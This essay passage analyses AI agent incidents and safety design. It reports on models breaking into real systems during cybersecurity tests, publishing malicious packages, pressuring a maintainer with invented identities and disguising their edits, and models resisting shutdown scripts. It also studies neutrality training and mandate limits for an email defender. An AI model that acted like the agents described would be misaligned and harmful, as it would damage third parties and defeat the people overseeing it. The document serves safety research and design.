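The most serious misconduct on record came from tests that lasted about a day. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to retrieve secret information from a practice target. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

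By most standards these were bounded tasks, because each would have been complete once the agent found one secret. The seven runs involved lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The table covers the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

| Model | When it turned to outside systems | What had happened before | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Action 67 of 1,881 | It had reached the real internet | The session timed out |
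| Internal research model | Action 772 of 1,329 | Its practice target had shut down | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Action 1,816 of 2,074 | It had failed to find the secret on its practice target | It lost access |

In the remaining incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. The model tried to abandon the task seven more times during the run, broke into a third party's machine and carried on until its token budget ran out.

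Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In the process, it spent hours trying to get accounts it needed and briefly looked for money. These are convergent subgoals on a small scale, in a task that would soon be over. They make sense as investments, because a run of many hours is long enough for an account to be worth the effort of getting it. Drexler's argument applies much better to a translator that finishes in seconds than to an agent that runs overnight.

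Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, tried to evade oversight or coordinated with other agents. The models kept pursuing the task past its limits, which Anthropic attributes to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and switching off some safeguards. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone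 challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI again explains that the agent was trying to complete its task. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. But the same behaviour occurred in runs with correct instructions.

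An agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. AISI had not set up any memory between runs, but the agents in effect created their own on the open internet. A company that divides a mandate into separate jobs could carefully read the notes its defender leaves for the next job and still miss notes left somewhere else.

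### What changes as a run goes on

Misconduct can happen in a short run, but the length of a run did affect how Mythos 5 behaved. Anthropic paused the record of the model's incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to the harmful package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of answers. The figure was about 15 per cent by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package around action 1,400.

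During the run, Mythos 5 clearly recognised only about 1 per cent of the results as coming from real systems. When Anthropic later showed each result separately to other copies of the model, the copies judged 79 per cent to come from real systems, so the evidence hadn't become weaker.

Instructions also became less effective over time. Anthropic replayed the run from points near the harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The table shows how often the model stopped.

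| Model turns between the reminder and the decision | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

This may be the most worrying result for a standing mandate. This model began to override a clear limit after a single turn of its own work, and the email defender could be working under an instruction the company gave a year ago.

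It is still doubtful that elapsed time caused the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's incident in short simulated runs. When an agent's history grows too long, software for long tasks replaces it with a summary so that the agent can continue. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, edited it and let the model continue for at most 50 turns. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked separately it usually said that doing so would harm someone real. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

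Fifty turns were enough because the summary supplied the history. The course an agent is already following seems to be what matters, and that course can carry over from a long job to a short one. A company that restarts its defender every night but passes on a summary of the day's work may therefore keep the problem it wanted to remove.

The choice of model also matters a great deal. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent, and the other four in 1 per cent or less. All the models faced the same scenarios, so the length of the assignment can't explain most of the difference. It may explain a little, because Opus 4.8 often reached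 its context limit and the researchers think it might have gone further in longer tests.

### Duration as exposure

A long assignment also gives an agent more occasions to go wrong, and this requires no change in its motives. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. If runs were independent, the chance of at least one such run in ten would be

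1 − (34/43)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 90%

Ten separate one-day jobs would thus carry a high risk even if no agent planned beyond its own day. Dividing the mandate removes reasons to plan ahead, but it doesn't reduce the number of days on which something can go wrong.

The 21 per cent comes from an unusual test and is weak evidence about office work. Anthropic had first found three incidents among 141,006 cybersecurity runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. They involved six runs, or about 0.004 per cent. The two figures don't count quite the same conduct, but they differ several thousandfold even though all the tests had an end. This suggests that the rate depends heavily on the model, its task and its access.

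More time can also give an agent more chances to stop. When Anthropic replayed a run from the point where its internal research model had recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43 per cent of the time and within 400 actions 90 per cent of the time. But if an agent that has justified continuing once tends to do so again, it could carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

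Misconduct in long runs may also result from the agent being stuck, rather than from the length of the run. A capture-the-flag run ends when the agent finds the secret, so the agent is stuck in most of the longest runs. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after its target had become unreachable or had resisted it for a long time. A count of misconduct by length of run would therefore partly measure how agents respond to tasks they can't finish.

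### The same task with and without an end date

In one Anthropic experiment, researchers told the internal research model that if a fault made its task impossible, it could end the task with a command and a valid reason, without penalty. When they replayed the run from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. When they started from a later point, where it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40 per cent of cases.

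Training seems to have a similar effect. When training Mythos 5, Anthropic left out some exercises that set an impossible task and reward the model for accepting failure. It now considers this omission a mistake. A version trained with more exercises of this general kind averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

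These results are relevant to standing mandates because these also give the agent no point at which it can declare success. The resemblance is only partial, because a defender can succeed at today's work, while the research model had nothing legitimate left to do. Permission to give up is also different from an end date, so the experiment doesn't show what an end date would have done.

The missing comparison would give the same model the same task with and without an end date. Suppose several copies of the email defender all work in identical simulated companies for 30 days. Half are told to work until the thirtieth day and half until further notice, with everything else the same. Researchers then count how often each group seeks administrator rights or hinders its own replacement.

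The formal account of incentives predicts a difference in the timing of power-seeking as well as in the total. In the earlier example, getting the rights takes 20 units and returns 1 unit a day. A defender that expects to finish on day 30 therefore gains only if it gets them before day 10, while one with no end date and a long optimisation horizon gains whenever it gets them. A decline in power-seeking as the end date approaches would be good evidence that agents respond to that date. If agents with and without an end date sought power at the same constant rate, that would suggest that habit, pressure or a poor sense of scope matters more.

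None of the studies described here makes this comparison. The business simulations vary the model and its tools, and the cybersecurity experiments vary the evidence, the reminders and the way out. Running the comparison would take much less work than the investigations that followed the incidents, but the results might be hard to interpret, because a model that recognizes that a company is simulated has no reason to believe in its end date. In the AISI scenarios, GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it received were fabricated, and the newer Claude models often suspected that their alignment was being tested.

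## Limits that can be written into a standing mandate

The company has to word its mandate before anyone has measured how agents respond to an end date. Its current instruction is "Keep the email assistant secure against prompt injection." It could add an expiry date, a budget, a target, a list of what attackers can do and a rule about the defender's survival. Each limits something different and can fail in a different way.

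### An expiry date that a person renews

Suppose the mandate ends every 90 days unless the security manager renews it. The company then has a regular chance to review the defender's work and change its mind. The review is of little use if the manager renews out of habit or relies on a report that the defender wrote about itself.

Expiry shortens the defender's optimisation horizon only if its score stops at the same date. Suppose it earns 1 unit for every day it runs, without discounting, and each 90-day term is renewed with probability *q*. It can then expect *q*/(1 − *q*) further terms. A 50 per cent chance of renewal gives it one more term on average, or 90 units, and a 90 per cent chance gives it nine, or 810 units. Persuading the manager to favour renewal could therefore add 720 units to its expected score, when it can earn only 90 before the expiry date. Scoring each term separately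 removes that reward, although the company may still copy whichever versions managers like to renew.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, discuss a stronger version in which the agent itself prefers to shut down after a set time. They doubt that anyone can find a duration long enough for the agent to be useful and short enough to be safe. The repair that took 90 days to show any benefit supports their doubt, because any job long enough to give the agent a reason to make the repair also gave it a reason to seize administrator rights.

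### A budget for each period

The online essay *The advantage of not being open-ended* describes a budget for a program that can improve other programs, including itself. The program first gets 10,000 processor cycles to propose how to divide another 10,000,000 between improving itself and improving a chess program. It then waits for a person to approve the split. People can check such a proposal fairly easily, but they would struggle to predict how far the program would improve itself if they simply asked for the best possible chess program.

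A commenter replied that the cap fails if the goal stays open-ended, because the program would look for ways around it, such as building a successor on another computer or persuading its owners to change their minds. The company's budget therefore has to count outside services and staff time as well as its own computers, and the defender needs a goal it can reach within that budget.

A monthly budget is also weaker than a single total. A defender with $10,000 a month can put $40,000 of work into obtaining administrator rights over four months. If checking a doubtful message costs 10 cents, an attacker can also use up the month's budget by sending 100,000 of them on the first day. The company should pay for routine checks separately and apply the cap to testing and repairs.

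### A target that the defender can miss

A mandate can set a target level of security at which the defender stops making improvements. For example, a separate team could try 299 new attacks each month, and if they all failed, the defender would make no further changes that month. The team needs to be separate because a defender that chose its own test attacks could pass by choosing weak ones.

A target limits a defender's effort only if the defender can reach it. A defender with a 99 per cent target would never reach it against attackers as strong as Google's best attacking agents, so it would behave much like one told to maximise security. The cybersecurity incidents also suggest that agents are more likely to overstep their limits when they are stuck. The mandate therefore needs to allow the defender to miss the target, report how far it got and wait for a decision.

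### Which attackers count, and whose orders count

The threat model described earlier leaves out some attacks, but this limit is less risky if the defender has a duty to report them. If it notices signs of a stolen password, for example, it tells the security team and leaves the response to them, so it needs no powers outside the mailbox. Attackers can abuse this duty by planting false signs to keep the team busy, and a real attack reported at midnight may be over before the team responds in the morning.

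The defender also has to know whose orders to follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it, so an email telling the defender to stop would have no authority by itself. But OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the document. A real stop order should therefore go through ordinary software that cuts the defender off, however the model interprets the order.

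### The defender's own survival

Even if the company scores the defender only on whether the mailbox is secure, the defender has a reason to resist being replaced by a worse successor. The mandate has to forbid that resistance, and the ban works only to the extent that the model obeys it.

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, managed to keep answering problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's figure fell to 2 per cent when the instruction also took priority over everything else. Researchers at Google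 DeepMind eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

Clear wording evidently helps a lot, but a reminder to Mythos 5 about scope lost much of its effect within a few turns. A rule that the defender reads once in January may have little effect by June, so software should repeat it before any important action.

### The mandate before and after

The original mandate was a single sentence: "Keep the email assistant secure against prompt injection." With the limits added, it might read:

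1. Until 31 March, and afterwards only if the security manager renews this order, stop instructions hidden in incoming email from taking effect in the assistant.
2. Assume that attackers can send any text by email, as often as they like, but can't log in as staff or alter the assistant's software. Report any other attack to the security team and take no action against it.
3. Each month, a separate team will try 299 new attacks. If they all fail, make no further improvements that month. If any succeeds, spend at most $10,000 on repairs, including outside services and staff time. If that isn't enough, report the result and wait.
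4. Change only the filter. Ask the security manager before changing anyone's access or the assistant's own powers.
5. Your continued operation is not part of what you protect. Do nothing to cause or prevent your renewal, replacement or shutdown.
6. If this order lapses, the filter will keep its last approved settings for seven days. After that, the assistant will stop reading new mail.

The new version requires less of the defender, since it leaves stolen passwords to other people and allows the defender to miss its target. It is also much easier to enforce, because ordinary software can apply the dates, spending cap and access restrictions. The fifth clause is the hardest to enforce from outside, because a defender can influence its renewal just by how it writes its reports.

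### Training a system to be neutral about how long it runs

Thornley and colleagues propose putting something like the fifth clause into the agent's preferences. They call a complete course of events up to shutdown a trajectory. Their condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), requires the agent to have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it over the other, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

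Under POST, the email defender would prefer 30 days without a breach to 30 days with one, but would have no preference between either of these and a 60-day run. Its preferences are therefore incomplete. If it were indifferent between the 60-day run and the 30 days with a breach, it would have to prefer the 30 days without a breach to the 60-day run. Thornley and colleagues chose incomplete preferences because the theorems that predict resistance to shutdown assume complete ones.

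Outside a laboratory, an agent can rarely choose exactly how long it runs, but it can make some run lengths more likely. Thornley and colleagues argue that, under further plausible conditions, an agent that satisfies POST will be neutral, meaning it will never give anything up to make one run length more likely than another. They compare an agent that is not neutral to a person who freely decides to settle a question with a coin toss and then pays to bias the coin.

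To train such agents, they put an agent through the same small task many times. In run number *i* of a series, collecting a coin of value *c* earns

λ<sup>*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup> × *c*/*m*

*N* is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current run length in that series, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and was 0.9 in the experiments.

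Dividing by *m* makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one. The other factor penalises whichever length the agent has chosen too often. Suppose there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one in eight of the first ten runs. In the eleventh, the exponent is 8 − 5 = 3 for a long run, which multiplies the reward by 0.73, and 2 − 5 = −3 for a short run, which multiplies it by 1.37. The agent can't tell the runs apart, so it can't deliberately alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy chooses each length with equal probability and then collects as much as it can.

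They tested the scheme in a small grid where a run lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The best coin was worth 3 in a long run and 2 in a short one. Agents with an ordinary reward almost always pressed the button, while those with the new reward pressed it about half the time. On a neutrality scale where 1 means a perfectly even choice, the new agents scored 0.99 and the ordinary ones 0.20. The new agents collected 90 per cent of the value available for their chosen run length, compared with 94 per cent for the ordinary agents.

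The scheme also tolerates errors in *m*, which matters because nobody will know the best possible result of a complicated task. Without the division by *m*, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one length offered ten times as much as the other. However, 0.5 is a modest score, since an agent gets it by choosing the same length 89 per cent of the time.

### The results with language models

Carissa Cullen and colleagues extended the method to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). Their April version reported near-maximum neutrality for a language model. They later found that the results were partly due to the order of the options, so they reran the experiments with larger models and put the options in random order.

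The corrected October version of *Towards shutdownable agents* covers four models, each trained on 2,048 questions. In a typical question, the model chose between shutting down after 50,000 steps and after 100,000, and between better and worse work at each length. On new questions, the trained models nearly always chose the better work and varied the length. Their neutrality scores were between 0.65 and 0.88, while choosing the length by a fair coin toss would score about 0.90 on average.

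A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower scores for a better chance of running longer. In one question, a model had a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, when its work would score 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a later one, when it would score 9. It could spend time on a script that cut the chance of early shutdown to 25 per cent, but its work would then score only 1 after an early shutdown or 7 after a later one. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but makes the work worse at either length, so a neutral agent declines it. The table shows how often the models accepted lower scores for a better chance of a longer run. "Ordinary" models had the same training with a conventional reward.

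| Model | Main test, ordinary | Main test, neutrality training | Small gains, ordinary | Small gains, neutrality training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training did more than add randomness. The trained models still took a similar step at least about 95 per cent of the time when it improved the work at one run length without harming it at the other. Even so, on the main test all four gave something up for a longer run in at least about two-thirds of their answers. Their answers to one-off questions about shutdown are also weak evidence of what an agent would do during months of work.

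### What neutrality would cost the company

Thorstad's main objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* is that neutral agents give up too much performance. In one of his grids, an ordinary agent presses a button to gain three more steps and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. The neutral agent still scores perfectly on "usefulness", because that measure compares its result only with the best possible for the run length it chose. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense, which they plan to test.

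This drawback seems minor for the email defender, because the company decides how long it runs. But an attacker may try to disable the defender before breaking in, and a neutral defender won't give up anything to prevent its own shutdown, whoever causes it. The company would need separate software to protect the defender, much as Drexler keeps security services separate from the programs they guard.

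Neutrality also does little to reduce the incentive to take control. If locking out a careless administrator makes the mailbox safer whether the defender runs for a day or a year, a neutral defender has as much reason to do it as any other. A discussion of the paper raised a similar question about agents that create other agents to work for them. The reply was that an agent satisfying POST would do this if it looked worthwhile at every run length. But exact copies would be neutral too, and the agent wouldn't use extra resources to hide them to avoid an early shutdown, so people would probably notice.

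The argument for neutrality also assumes that resisting shutdown always has some downside for the agent. Thornley and colleagues call their case for conditions like this plausible but "somewhat speculative". They hope that neutrality will be easier to train than good values, because it is simple and trainers can easily see which run length an agent chose. That seems reasonable, but in the language-model results, the trained behaviour carries over only partly to situations unlike those in training.

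### Duration as a legal test

A government could limit duration for every developer at once. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes a rule based on how far ahead a system plans. It defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The main example is a reinforcement learning agent with a long horizon. Michael Cohen, who also worked on the sealed-room design, discussed the proposal in an interview with the Center for AI Policy.

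Cohen's reasoning applies to standing mandates. An agent that has secured a high reward can always put more effort into reducing its risk of interruption, because that risk never falls to zero. Safety tests can't rule out that a capable agent would do so. A fully realistic test would give the agent a real chance to escape, and an agent that recognised a test as artificial would have reason to behave well until its release. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly controlling the resources needed to build them, and making reporting mandatory.

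A regulator would have to recognise such an agent before anyone built it. In the interview, Cohen suggests listing the abilities that would let an agent escape human control, then estimating the computing power and type of training needed to produce them. Systems below the threshold would be exempt, as would systems that only imitate people. Cohen calls computing power a crude measure and accepts that the ban would cover some harmless agents.

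The definition of a long-term planning agent separates the cases in the email example quite well. It excludes a filter that judges one message at a time, however many years the company uses it. It includes a planner that spends an hour choosing the best ten-year security plan, although the ban would apply only if the planner were also very capable. But the definition covers only systems *designed* to plan far ahead, while Carlsmith's coin collector might acquire a long-term goal that nobody intended. It also gives no figure for how far ahead a system must plan to count as long-term.

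Without the capability threshold, the rule would cover far too much. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* gives the balance module of a walking robot as an example of a process that should go on forever, and few people would want such a module to require a licence.

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, objects that a training threshold misses the computation agents perform during use, which now gives them much of their reasoning ability. Osogami would instead limit the number of consecutive actions an agent may take before a person steps in. Developers would tell a regulator what actions the agent can take, what its limit is and what evidence shows that sequences shorter than the limit are safe. The limit could rise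 as the evidence accumulated.

An action limit is much easier to check than a planning horizon, but the right number is hard to find. A limit of 50 would have paused the models before they turned to outside systems in all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. But if checking a message counted as an action, a defender that handles 500 messages a day would have to pause for a person ten times a day. Osogami would let developers count only actions with real effects outside the system. That helps, but blocking a message would still count. Osogami also has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance, as some did in AISI's tests.

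### When a limit gives attackers an opening

Any limit that interrupts the defence may help attackers. Suppose the mandate expires on a Friday evening and the defence stops until the manager returns on Monday morning. Attackers send 30 hidden instructions over the weekend, each with a 5 per cent chance of success without the defence and 0.5 per cent with it. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 79 per cent without the defence and 14 per cent with it. Attackers who know the expiry date can save their best attempts for that weekend.

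Pausing for approval causes the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI instructs its models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level principles conflict. For a mail filter, inaction could mean letting every message through or holding every message back, so the company using the filter has to choose one in advance. Holding messages back protects the company's secrets but also lets an attacker stop its mail by provoking a pause. After a few such stoppages, staff will probably ask for automatic approval.

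This objection doesn't apply to the target, the threat model, the rule about survival or neutrality training, because none of them switches the defence off at a particular time. It doesn't apply to a budget either, as long as routine checks don't depend on it. Expiry and approval also avoid the problem if the company applies them only to work that can wait. The defender has to block a suspicious message at once, and staff can release it later if the defender was wrong. Removing an administrator's access can usually wait until Monday, and it is the kind of action the company most wants a person to approve.

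The sixth clause of the new mandate follows this division. When the order lapses, testing and repairs stop, but the filter continues with fixed settings. Leaving it on carries little risk of power-seeking because it doesn't plan, but it will become less effective as attackers improve. Seven days is a guess at how long fixed settings remain good enough. After that, the assistant stops reading new mail and staff have to read it themselves, which should prompt someone to ask the manager for a decision.
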